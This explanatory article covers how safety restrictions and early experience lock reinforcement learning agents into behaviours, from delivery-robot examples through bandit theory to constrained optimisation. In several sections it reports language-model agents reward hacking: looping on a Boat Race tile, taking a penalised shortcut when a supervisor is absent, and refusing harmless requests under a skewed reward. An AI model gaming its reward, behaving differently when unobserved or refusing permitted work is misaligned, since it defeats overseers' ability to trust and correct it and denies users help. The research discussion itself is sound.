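# When safety restrictions lock a learning agent into its early behaviour

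## What does it mean for a safety restriction to lock in a behaviour?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because trial and error can cause damage, engineers often add safety restrictions, which are rules, penalties or training terms that limit what the machine tries or what it can learn to do. A restriction can also lock in behaviour the machine has already learned, whether good or bad.

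Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a block of flats. It earns 10 points per delivery, minus one point for each minute of travel. The road takes six minutes. In its first week, the robot finds a three-minute shortcut through a communal garden, where its wheels crush the flower beds, but the score doesn't count this damage. A towpath is even faster and harmless, but the robot has taken it only once, when a locked gate stretched the trip to eight minutes. The operator, worried about accidents, now limits the robot to routes it has driven at least ten times without a collision. The garden route qualifies, but the towpath never can, because the rule forbids the nine more trips it needs.

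### An agent that makes its own data

The robot is an *agent*, the part of the system that chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them, usually by giving each action a probability in each situation. The points are its *observed reward*, or *reward* for short, which is the score that training uses. *Hidden performance* is how well the agent does what its designers wanted, including how it treats the flower beds, and training does not use it. A *value estimate* is the agent's current estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. After one unlucky trip, the robot's value estimate for the towpath is 2 points. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, to learn about them.

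An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value is called greedy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes two simple ways to make such an agent try other actions. One is to have it act at random with a small fixed probability. If it does so one time in ten and has two actions to choose from, it takes the lower-rated action 5 per cent of the time, however low the rating. The other, Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of choosing each action depend on the estimates. In the overview's worked example, an action rated 4.9 against 5.1 is chosen 45 per cent of the time, and an action rated 1 against 9 is almost never chosen. A poor early estimate can therefore prevent the trials that would improve it.

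A reinforcement learning agent uses its current policy to generate the experience it learns from (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023, *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*), whereas a program learning to label photographs gets the same photographs whatever labels it gives them. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters by training pairs of agents on 57 Atari video games. One agent played, and the other learned from the recorded play, with the same network design and the same batches of data in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn the games adequately. In a harsher test, they copied a trained agent's network, froze the original, and kept training the copy on data from the original's play. The copy's play got worse rapidly in all but the easiest games. Their main explanation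 is that the passive agent overrates actions that seldom appear in the data and can't correct the error by trying them.

An agent's data also narrow as its policy settles, even without a safety restriction. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained an agent in a maze where a coloured signal at the start shows which of two goals gives a reward. The trained agent takes one path for green and another for purple, so it can soon choose the goal from its position alone and ignore the signal. When the researchers added ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other, it could no longer pick the right goal.

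### What restrictions narrow

Limits on *actions* include constraints, which cap a measured harm such as collisions per episode (one run of the task), and safe sets, which confine the agent to the actions, states or settings that an algorithm has certified as safe so far. Limits on *outcomes* are mostly side-effect penalties, which deduct reward when the agent changes its surroundings in ways the task does not require. Limits on *changes to the policy* include clipping and the KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to shift an action's probability past a set margin in one round of training. The KL penalty is applied during training and grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from those of a fixed earlier policy, called the reference policy. Pessimism limits *trust in the unfamiliar* by treating poorly known actions or outcomes as if they were bad.

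The operator's ten-trip rule is a crude safe set. Other restrictions could also have kept the robot in the garden. Pessimism would lower the towpath's estimated value because the robot has driven it only once. A KL penalty with the first week's policy as its reference would discourage the robot from giving up that week's habits. A cap on collisions would not rule out the garden route, since the robot collides with nothing there. A side-effect penalty might have helped if someone had listed flower beds among the effects that count.

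### Two forms of lock-in

*Lock-in* means that an agent keeps a behaviour because it no longer gathers, or no longer acts on, experience that would change it. A policy should become more settled as it finds behaviour that works, so settling alone is not lock-in. *Long-MDR* (2026), which studies language models that carry out research over 75 or more rounds of tool use, distinguishes this healthy convergence from premature collapse. After a collapse, one early choice about which source to trust can determine which parts of the search remain open. The agent still produces long runs and uses up tool calls while repeating nearly identical searches, so training appears active even though exploration has stopped.

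The robot on its ten-trip rule no longer gathers the experience it needs, but an agent can also fail to learn from experience it already has. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) deliberately caused this failure in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They let an agent in control of a simulated four-legged runner collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those points alone, and then resumed ordinary training. Almost a million new data points later, it had not recovered. They also took the stored experience of an agent that had failed after too many updates per step and gave it to a fresh network, which learned the task quickly, so the data had been good enough. They attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning that the network had fitted itself too closely to its first experiences. The cause is still open, and according to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement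 Learning* (2024), a survey, later work has moved towards faults that researchers can measure inside the network, such as neurons that have stopped responding.

One form of lock-in is over-caution, where the agent does very little. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a grid map of an island, with a goal to reach and water that ended the episode with a penalty. Early failures lowered the value estimates for every square, including dry land. The agent explored less and ended up moving between two or three squares near its start until the 100-step limit ran out, which kept it out of the water but also away from the goal. When the researchers gave the agent each square's distance from the water as an extra input, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal under the same penalty. The over-caution therefore came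 from the penalty combined with the agent's inability to tell risky squares from safe ones. The size of the penalty also matters. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) point out in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* that low collision penalties can lead to reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration.

In the other form, as with the robot, the agent keeps a harmful behaviour because it earns reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on Boat Race, a small circuit with arrow tiles that give reward to an agent crossing them in the racing direction. The designers want laps, but the models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile and collect the reward each time. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled at an observed reward of about 22, with hidden performance near zero. A much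 larger model, with no training on the task, drove proper laps and scored about 24 on observed reward and 48 on hidden performance. Training uses the observed reward, which is nearly the same for both behaviours.

That experiment used no strong safety restriction; the training included a KL penalty, but with a weight of only 0.01. Agents can therefore lock themselves into a behaviour without a strong restriction. Adding one after the habit has formed removes some of the remaining ways the agent could abandon it.

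### Wrong estimates and wrong rewards

Whether more exploration would free a locked-in agent depends on what is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's designers would count each garden crossing as 5 points of damage.

| Route | Usual trip | Observed reward | Damage | Hidden performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 6 minutes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Garden | 3 minutes | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Towpath | 2 minutes | 8 | 0 | 8 |

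The robot estimates the towpath's value at 2, but it really earns 8. This is an *estimation error*, meaning that the agent is wrong about which behaviour earns the most observed reward. A few more trips would correct the estimate. The robot would then leave the garden, since 8 is more than 7, even if nobody mentioned the flower beds.

If the towpath instead takes four minutes, it earns 6, and the garden becomes the highest-scoring route in town. A robot with perfect estimates for every street would still drive through the garden, even though its hidden performance there is 2, compared with 6 on the towpath. This is a *reward error*, a mismatch between the observed reward and the behaviour the designers want. The result, high observed reward through behaviour the designers did not want, is usually called *reward hacking*. Further exploration cannot correct a reward error, because every new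 trip is scored in the same faulty way. It may even make things worse, since the robot may find a one-minute cut through a school playground that earns 9.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general version of this. Their example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so that standing there gives the maximum score. Rewards in their model run from 0 to 1. Every world has a mirror world where each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the sensor's faults change so that the agent observes the same scores. Whatever the agent does over *t* steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t*. Doing well in one therefore means doing badly in the other, and the agent can't learn from experience which world it is in. So every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst policy.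 The proof assumes the sensor can fail in any way, whereas real sensors fail in more limited ways. Everitt and colleagues get positive results when they cap the number of states with a faulty reward and assume that in some states, such as those in the laboratory, the designers have made sure the reward is correct.

Experiments with language models support this. Absent Supervisor is another small grid, with a penalty tile on the shortcut to the goal. While a supervisor is present, stepping on the tile subtracts 30 points from both observed reward and hidden performance. While the supervisor is away, it lowers only hidden performance, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports totals of 47 observed and 17 hidden for the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao prompted their models to consider unexplored regions and question the obvious move. The models explored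 more at first, but settled on the shortcut like the others once they found it. Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration, which seems only half right. With the supervisor away, the safe detour earns less observed reward than the shortcut, so training would push even a model that had found the detour back onto the tile.

Some evidence suggests that more training on a faulty reward makes matters worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison between the language model DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a sibling with further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases on a tool-use benchmark, and R1-Zero did so in 13.9 per cent. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the difference reflects reward training as a whole, not exploration alone. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed models that answer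 questions about images and found that the training score rose while its agreement with a more reliable judge steadily worsened.

An agent can lock into the same kind of behaviour because its estimates are wrong or because its reward is. The over-cautious agent on Mani and colleagues' island underestimated a goal that was worth reaching, while some of the models in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* learned to refuse harmless requests because the reward was skewed towards refusing. Either error can cause harmful habits too. Çağatan and Zhao also trained models on an island grid, where the smaller ones walked straight into the water because they lost fewer points by ending quickly than by wandering about. The score on that island is correct, and one run of the 14-billion-parameter model found a policy that scored better. More or better exploration could in principle lead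 the smaller models to that policy, but in Absent Supervisor the reward itself has to change.

### The case for restricting anyway

Lifting restrictions until the agent has learned properly is risky because some mistakes are permanent. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot's torque limit, the most twisting force its motors may apply. Exceeding it even once can damage the hardware beyond repair. The survey therefore separates limits on the average cost over a whole run, which allow an occasional violation, from limits that must hold at every step, such as a car's minimum distance from other vehicles. A mistake can also become irreversible well before any visible harm. Pham and colleagues describe a vehicle that is still accelerating after it has passed its minimum braking distance, when no later action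 can prevent a collision.

An agent that explores by acting at random a tenth of the time will also do so when it needs to brake. Allowing unrestricted trial and error means accepting the consequences, often on behalf of bystanders. It isn't reliably better for learning either, since a wrecked robot can't gather more data, and how an agent can keep learning when some errors are fatal is a formal problem in its own right. Mohan and colleagues warn that safe exploration may make learning less efficient. Yet Pham and colleagues, who trained a system to recognise actions that lead to unavoidable collisions and then blocked them, found that their agents reached higher rewards in fewer rounds of training. The difference presumably depends on which trials a restriction removes, since blocking the hundredth crash into the same wall loses very little information.

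Restrictions can also address reward hacking directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes smaller training updates wherever the reward is likely to be wrong, so that the agent learns less from it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacking that comes from a flawed reward, which generally calls for a new reward, from hacking that comes from gaps in the environment, which usually call for bug fixes or explicit constraints, though it describes the line between them as fuzzy. The communal garden case falls between the two, because a fence would have kept the robot out from the first day even though the score would still have been faulty. The operator's rule did not keep the robot out because it counted collisions, and there were none in the garden.

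## Why does an agent that avoids bad experiences keep its mistaken beliefs?

Even without the operator's ten-trip rule, a greedy delivery robot would never go back to the towpath, because its one unlucky trip left the route rated at 2 points instead of 8. With no further trips to correct it, that underestimate can last for ever. The robot can correct an overestimate, because a high rating leads it to take the route again. Suppose it once got through a back lane in two minutes, when the lane normally takes nine. It rates the lane at 8, above the garden's 7, so it takes the lane again. This trip takes nine minutes and earns 1 point, the lane's average drops to 4.5, and the robot returns to the garden.

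Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after a cat in Mark Twain's *Following the Equator* (1897) that sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on one again, even a cold one. The effect can occur without faulty reasoning, because early results are partly luck and make some options look better than they are and others worse. A learner that repeats whatever has gone well collects more results from the options it overrates, and those results lower its estimates towards the truth. It collects no more results from the options it underrates, so the errors that remain are mostly underestimates. According to Denrell and March, the bias especially affects risky options and new ones. A risky option is more likely to start with a bad result even when its average is good, and a new one has no earlier results to offset a bad start.

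### A worked example

Suppose a habit always gives a reward of 0.5, while an alternative gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The alternative is better on average, at 0.6. But a learner that tries it once and then decides has a 40% chance of getting 0 and returning to the habit for good. Forcing the learner to try it three times helps only a little, since there is still about a 35% chance that it fails at least twice and looks worse than the habit. After ten forced trials, the chance that it looks worse is about 17%, and the chance that the two look equal is about 20%.

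Those figures assume that the learner decides only once. A greedy learner keeps deciding, so an alternative that survives its trial period can still fall to a later run of bad luck, and one such run is enough. If the learner drops the alternative as soon as its average goes below 0.5, it eventually abandons the better option about 67 times in 100 after one forced trial, 59 after three and 41 after ten. (The lead of successes over failures is a random walk. It drifts upwards, but from a level start it still has a chance of 0.4/0.6, or two in three, of dropping below zero at some point.)

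A safety designer might add a penalty for each failure. This would lower the alternative's true average by 0.4 times the penalty, making the two options equally good at a penalty of 0.25.

| Penalty per failure | True average of the alternative | Looks worse after 1 trial | After 3 trials | After 10 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 40% | 35% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 40% | 35% | 37% |
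| 1 | 0.20 | 40% | 78% | 83% |

With a penalty of 0.2, the alternative is still the better choice, but the learner now draws the wrong conclusion from ten trials more than twice as often, because five successes out of ten no longer bring the average up to 0.5. Each mistaken choice loses less reward, though, at 0.02 instead of 0.1. With a penalty of 1, the habit becomes the better choice, and the learner is right to stay with it. The penalty is meant to have this effect if failures really do that much harm. If they don't, the designer has replaced an error in the learner's estimates with an error in its reward. And where most actions carry some risk of a heavy penalty, the learner may end up doing almost nothing, like the agent on Mani and colleagues' island.

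### Learners that avoid only a little

Few learners drop an option completely. A firm that prefers graduates of one university will still hire a few from another when it runs short. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias survives in such cases. In Denrell's illustration, an option's payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner samples the option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average of the first two is positive and only one more otherwise. Its final estimate is the average of all its samples. Over many such learners, the final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7 per cent are negative.

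The bias comes from the weight that the first impression keeps. After a first average of +1, ten new samples dilute the two old ones, and the expected final average is 1/6. After a first average of −1 there is only one new sample, and the expected final average is −2/3. In general, let *u* be the option's true average and *w* the share of all samples that come from the first round. The later samples average *u* whatever happened before, so

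expected final average = *u* + covariance of *w* with the first-round average.

If a learner samples more after good results, *w* is large exactly when the first round went badly, so the covariance and the bias are both negative. The bias is larger in size when payoffs vary more. A learner that sampled more after bad results would instead overrate the option.

Even learners that allow for small samples can keep underestimating an option. Denrell considers Bayesian learners, which start from correct beliefs about how good options tend to be and revise them by the rules of probability. In Denrell's model, most of these learners end up underestimating, although their estimates are unbiased on average. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose an option's success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The learner tries it once, gives up after a failure, and after a success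 tries it so often that it learns the true rate. Half the learners fail at once and are left with an estimate of 1/3. The other half learn the true rate, and a quarter of them find that it is below 1/2. So 62.5 per cent of learners hold an estimate below 1/2, although the average estimate is exactly 1/2. The learners that gave up judged their evidence correctly, but a quarter of the options they abandoned succeed more than half the time, and they never try those options again to find out.

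### Settling on the wrong option for ever

Economists and computer scientists study this problem as a *bandit*, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, named after the slot machine. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild applied it to a seller who doesn't know which of two prices will earn more. Even if the seller experiments optimally, given that they value profit today above profit later, they have a positive chance of settling permanently on the worse price, because at some point another experiment costs more than it is likely to bring in. This is called *incomplete learning*, which means that with some probability the learner chooses the best option only finitely many times, even if it goes on choosing for ever.

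A greedy learner ignores the value of experimenting. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) establishes exactly when such a learner fails, for any finite set of possibilities for the options' average rewards. Failure depends on whether the learner's situation contains a *decoy*. In the worked example, the decoy is a possible world where the alternative averages only 0.3, which makes the habit the best option. The habit averages 0.5 in both that world and the real one, so the learner can repeat it a million times without discovering which world it is in. If a decoy exists and the learner starts with one sample of each option, there is a positive chance that it never chooses the best option again. Even if that chance is very small, the expected *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option, grows in proportion to time.

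Greedy learning succeeds when there is no decoy, and its regret grows only logarithmically with time. Slivkins and colleagues call this condition *self-identifiability*, meaning that knowing an inferior option's exact average reward is enough to show that it is inferior. If the learner in the example knew that the two averages add up to 1.1, it could work out from the habit's 0.5 that the alternative averages 0.6, without trying it. They also show that any reasonable learner succeeds under this condition, so a greedy learner's success reflects the problem more than the learner. In several standard families of bandit, including those where rewards depend linearly on an option's features, almost every case contains a decoy. The theorem extends to reinforcement learning over repeated episodes, with whole policies in place of single options.

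Varied circumstances can substitute for exploration. Suppose the payoff depends linearly on features that change from round to round, as when a website serves many different visitors. A greedy learner then sees enough combinations, whatever it chooses, to work out how each feature affects the payoff. Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoy exists when the circumstances are diverse enough, but that decoys can still exist when one option's features never overlap with those of the others. A restriction that keeps an agent in familiar conditions could therefore remove a source of information that nobody had thought of as exploration.

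Starting with more data may only slowly reduce the risk of a lasting mistake. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a line of customers who each read all earlier reviews and choose one of two products, which is equivalent to a single learner choosing repeatedly. When the products are close in quality, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better one again can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the number of initial samples. A hundred times as many samples may therefore cut the risk only tenfold. Pessimistic customers, who judge each product by the low end of its plausible range of quality, fail about as often as neutral ones. Optimists, who judge by the high end, go back to poorly known products, and a small fraction of strong optimists is enough to keep the whole line learning.

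Banihashem and colleagues also prove a simple result for greedy Bayesian learners. Suppose a learner correctly expects option A to average 0.6 and option B 0.5, and always takes the option it currently expects more from. Then with probability at least 0.1, the size of the gap, it never tries B. The expected lead of A over B changes as results from A come in, but if the learner's beliefs are correct, the lead still averages 0.1 across all possible runs. In any run where the learner switches to B, the lead at that moment is zero or less. The runs that never switch must therefore bring the average up to 0.1, and since the lead can't exceed 1, they must be at least a tenth of all runs. In many of them A really is better, but under mild assumptions about the starting beliefs, there is a positive chance that B is better and the learner never tries it.

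Planning a few steps ahead doesn't solve the problem either. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) let each customer make several choices in a row, so that experimenting early can improve later choices in the same visit. If each try carries even a small penalty, the customers as a group still have a positive chance of giving up on the better option, for any fixed visit length.

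### Learning traps in people

The hot stove effect in its original form depends on bad luck, but people also get stuck when outcomes aren't random, by generalising too far from one bad result. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term *learning trap* for a stable false belief that forms despite extensive experience. Their participants reliably fell into one, even with interventions that should have helped. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* traces this kind of trap to selective attention, where people sort things by some of their features and ignore the rest.

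Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, built a child-friendly version. They showed 42 adults a series of 16 black or white blocks with spots or stripes. Three of the four kinds were "zaffs", which earned one star when placed on a machine. Placing the fourth kind, say white with stripes, lost the player two stars. Putting a block aside did not change the number of stars and gave no information. Someone who sees a white striped block fail may decide that white blocks are bad, and will then put aside the white spotted ones, which are good.

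Most of the adults did something like this. By the end, 69 per cent followed a rule based on a single feature and 10 per cent had the correct rule. They tried only 59 per cent of the good blocks, and the share did not rise as the game went on. Of 64 children aged four to seven, 70 per cent found the correct rule, and the children tried 84 per cent of the good blocks. This comparison favours the children, because the researchers had excluded another 31 whose final answers did not match what they had seen. A follow-up that treated both ages alike still found that children explored and learned more, although they expected losses from the unfamiliar blocks just as adults did. In the last experiment, Liquin and Gopnik gave each age group the kind of evidence the other tends to collect, and each group then learned like the other. The adults' false beliefs therefore seem to result mainly from leaving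 some blocks untried.

### Early experience inside the network

The way a neural network learns can also make the effects of early experience last. Nikishin and colleagues called this *primacy bias* in 2022. In their most extreme case, a four-legged runner never recovered from its first 100 data points. They countered the bias by resetting the last layers of the network (or all of a small one) to random values at regular intervals, while keeping all the stored experience. The typical score rose by about a quarter on 26 Atari games and by about 30 per cent on simulated robots, with little gain on tasks where the agent was already doing well. Deleting the stored experience as well made performance much worse.

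Researchers now usually treat the problem as part of *plasticity loss*, a network's declining ability to learn anything new. Besides neurons that stop responding, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists weights that keep growing and a collapse in feature rank, meaning the network represents different situations in fewer and fewer distinct ways. These faults need a different remedy from the hot stove effect. If someone reset the delivery robot's network but kept its records, those records would still contain only one towpath trip, which took eight minutes. A reset also makes an agent perform worse for a while. Nikishin and colleagues' agents recovered within a few thousand steps, but a lapse that is harmless in a simulation may be dangerous on a street.

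### When avoidance is the right choice

Avoiding what went badly is often sensible. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, calls the tendency to return to what seems good "usually adaptive", and Denrell points out that it makes little sense to keep sampling an option for a fixed number of rounds once the first few show it to be far worse than the others. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning protects good options from hasty rejection, but also makes a learner more likely to stay with options that are bad and will remain so. In the worked example, ten forced trials of the alternative earn 1 point more on average than the habit when failures carry no penalty, but 3 points less when each failure carries a 1-point penalty, and the learner can't tell in advance which case it is in.

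A biased belief need not lead to a worse result. In Liquin and Gopnik's first two experiments, the adults finished with 9.64 stars on average and the children with 9.41 stickers, scored the same way, although far more of the children had found the correct rule. Trying every block would have left a player with 8, following a one-feature rule perfectly with 12, and following the correct rule perfectly with 16. The children hit bad blocks while learning the rule and had little time left to use it. An agent that will run for years has more to gain from ten extra trials, but only if it survives them all, because the loss from an abandoned option keeps adding up while the loss from the trials happens once.

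## Do limits on unsafe actions leave agents stuck in over-cautious behaviour?

An agent has to survive its trials to learn from them, so engineers often put a ceiling on the harm it may do and let training find the best behaviour below that ceiling. The usual mathematical form is the *constrained Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. The constrained version adds a second score, the cost, for example 1 for each collision. Let *R*(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode and *C*(π) its expected total cost, with later steps often counting slightly less than earlier ones. The task is then to

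maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the limit that the designers choose. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, argue that this is a more natural way to state a safety requirement than a penalty in the reward, because the right size of penalty is hard to find. A limit of one collision per hundred trips avoids the question of how many parcels a collision is worth.

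The limit applies to the finished policy. An agent that starts with no knowledge will probably exceed the limit while learning, and the way training then pushes it back below the limit can make it over-cautious.

### How a limit becomes a price

The most common approach is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the limit into a price. Training maximises *R*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*), where the *multiplier* λ is the number of points the agent loses per unit of cost. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. The adjustment is

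new λ = old λ + step size × (*C*(π) − *d*), but never below zero,

so the price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose a robot is learning to cross a busy yard and earns 10 points per crossing. A beginner has two collisions per crossing, a practised robot has 0.2, and the limit is 0.5. The robot can also stay put, which earns no points and causes no collisions. If each collision carries a penalty of λ points, a beginner's crossing is worth 10 − 2λ, so staying put is at least as good once λ reaches 5. A practised robot's crossing is worth 10 − 0.2λ, which is better than staying put until λ reaches 50. Between those two values, crossing is worthwhile only for a robot that has practised, and the robot can practise only by crossing.

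If the penalty per collision starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, the penalty rises by 0.75 in each round that the inexperienced robot crosses. After seven rounds it exceeds 5, and the robot stops crossing. With no collisions, the penalty falls by 0.25 a round, and two rounds later crossing is worthwhile again. Until practice reduces the collisions, the robot crosses in about one round out of four, which keeps the average at exactly 0.5 collisions per round. A fixed penalty of 6 points per collision would have kept the robot still permanently.

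This recovery requires a reasonably loose limit. With a limit of 0.01, the penalty falls by only 0.005 a round while the robot stands still, so the robot waits 195 rounds before it tries again. With a limit of 0, the penalty never falls, because the robot can't get below the limit. A high starting penalty also delays the first attempt. The example makes recovery easier than it might be in practice, because the robot switches back as soon as crossing becomes the better choice. If a real policy's probability of crossing has dropped almost to zero, the robot collects hardly any crossings to learn from, so lowering the penalty has little effect.

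Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the ordinary update to the penalty weight is integral control, which responds to the running total of past errors. Early violations therefore keep the weight raised until the agent has been under the limit by an equal total amount. The delay also makes the weight overshoot and swing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a weight that adjusts too slowly permits violations, while one that adjusts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative. Stooke and colleagues damped the swings by adding terms for how far the agent is currently over the limit and how fast that is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the swings further with a controller that includes both the ordinary update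 and Stooke and colleagues' version as special cases. Where each state has its own weight, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compensates for the delay by adding an immediate penalty that grows with the square of the violation. These methods all tie the weight more closely to the agent's current behaviour, but none gives new experience of the yard to a robot that has stopped crossing it.

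A low score under a safety limit does not prove that an agent is over-cautious. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk with a speed limit set at half the speed of an unconstrained agent. On the humanoid robot, a standard Lagrangian method scored 471 and their own method scored 4,530. Both stayed within the limit of 20.1, at 18.9 and 18.6 respectively. The limit left room for a much better policy, but the weaker agent was already using almost all of its allowance, so its low score seems to have come from something other than caution.

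### Agents that stop moving

Mani and colleagues produced a clearer case by tightening the limit step by step. In their task, a simulated hand turns a pen to a target angle. Dropping the pen counts as 1 towards the limit, and the hand can't pick it up again, so the limit is roughly the share of episodes that may end in a drop. They used Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to satisfy the limit at every update instead of adding a weighted penalty for violations. As the limit fell, the hand dropped the pen less often and its policy became more conservative. At a limit of 0.01, it did not move at all. Agents given a limit of 0 also learned nothing about the task, so the main experiments allowed 0.1. In a method that does use a weighted penalty, a higher starting weight made training safer but reduced exploration, and the final policies performed worse.

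The over-cautious agents in the grid world Island Navigation had no limit on unsafe actions, only a fixed penalty for entering the water. They had no action for staying in place, so the closest they could get was moving back and forth between a few squares. The researchers used four maps with different starts, goals and water so that an agent couldn't just memorise a route. The agent that also received the distance to the water as an input gave low values to squares beside the water but high values to squares three steps away. The over-cautious agent gave those farther squares values as low as the rest.

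Robots rarely come with a measure of how close they are to danger, so Mani and colleagues had their agents learn one. After each episode, the program labels every state the agent visited with the number of steps (actions) left before something went wrong, or with a maximum value if nothing did. A second network, the steps-to-cost model, learns from these labels to predict how many steps are left, giving a probability for each range of steps. The policy then receives this prediction as an extra input. The method doesn't block any actions or change the reward.

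They tested the idea on the pen task, a driving simulator, and two navigation tasks in which an agent must reach a goal or press the right button while avoiding hazards. The CPO results below are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with steps-to-cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pen | Reward | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Pen | Drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving | Successful trips | 9% | 47% |
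| Driving | Total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Goal | Reward | 6.25 | 11.63 |
| Goal | Cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Button | Reward | 0.91 | 2.21 |
| Button | Cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 |

Reward rose and violations fell on every task. An agent that had only become bolder would normally have had more accidents, so the extra input probably helped it tell where it could safely be bolder. Better information would also help a reckless agent, so these results are weaker evidence of over-caution than the motionless hand. The runs also varied widely, with a driving success rate of 47 per cent and a spread of 34 percentage points either way.

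The kind of information mattered. When the researchers supplied a single estimate of the chance of failure under the current policy, CPO did no better, because it already computes something similar. The model also covers only the next 40 or 80 steps, so the start of a long one-way track that ends in disaster appears safe.

Mani and colleagues also tried periodic resets of the network, the remedy for primacy bias, on their over-cautious agents. The resets caused significantly more failures during training and did not improve performance much. An agent that loses its learned caution in a reset has to fail again to relearn it.

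### Limiting the worst cases

A limit on expected cost treats a small harm in every episode the same as a disaster in a few. Some designers therefore limit the average cost of the worst episodes instead. This measure is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. If *X* is the cost of an episode and *q* is the level that only the worst share α of episodes reach, then

CVaR = the expected value of *X*, given that *X* is at least *q*.

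At α = 0.05, it is the average cost of the worst 5 per cent.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied such a limit in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using GuardedMaze, a small world with two paths to a goal. The long path always costs 4. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't see the guard in advance. With a guard in 15 per cent of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit of 5. But a guard is always present in the worst 5 per cent of episodes, so the short path's CVaR is 20 and only the long path to the goal is acceptable. Doing nothing is also acceptable because it costs 0, but it earns a poor reward. The agent loses a point per step for up to 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal, so even a very late arrival is 16 points better than never arriving.

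An agent with a limit on expected cost took the short path in all ten training runs, as it should. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), an existing method that limits CVaR through a multiplier, found the long path in six runs out of ten, and in only three when the guard appeared in just 10 per cent of episodes. Agents that got stuck took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think these agents overestimated the cost of the long path, which they had explored too little. This happened even though the researchers had placed a bonus point in one corner of the maze to draw agents towards it.

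Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), separates two kinds of uncertainty. The risk from the guard is random, and more experience will not remove it, whereas the cost of the long path is uncertain only because the agent has seldom been there. ORAC trains several cost estimators on the same experience and treats disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. Suppose two estimators put the worst-case cost of the long path at 4 and 8. Their average of 6 is over the limit, but their standard deviation is 2, and in GuardedMaze ORAC subtracts twice that amount. This gives an optimistic estimate of 2, so the path is worth trying. If both estimators put the short path at 20, the standard deviation is zero, so the estimate stays at 20 and the agent still avoids that path.

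ORAC instead adds a bonus to reward where the reward estimators disagree. It also lowers the weight on cost when the optimistic cost estimate is below the limit. This optimism affects only the actions the agent tries during training, which must stay within a set distance of what the learned policy would have done. The policy still learns from the ordinary cautious estimates. With this change, the agent found the long path in all ten runs with the more common guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. Ten runs per setting is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 18 successes out of 20 with the change and 9 out of 20 without it.

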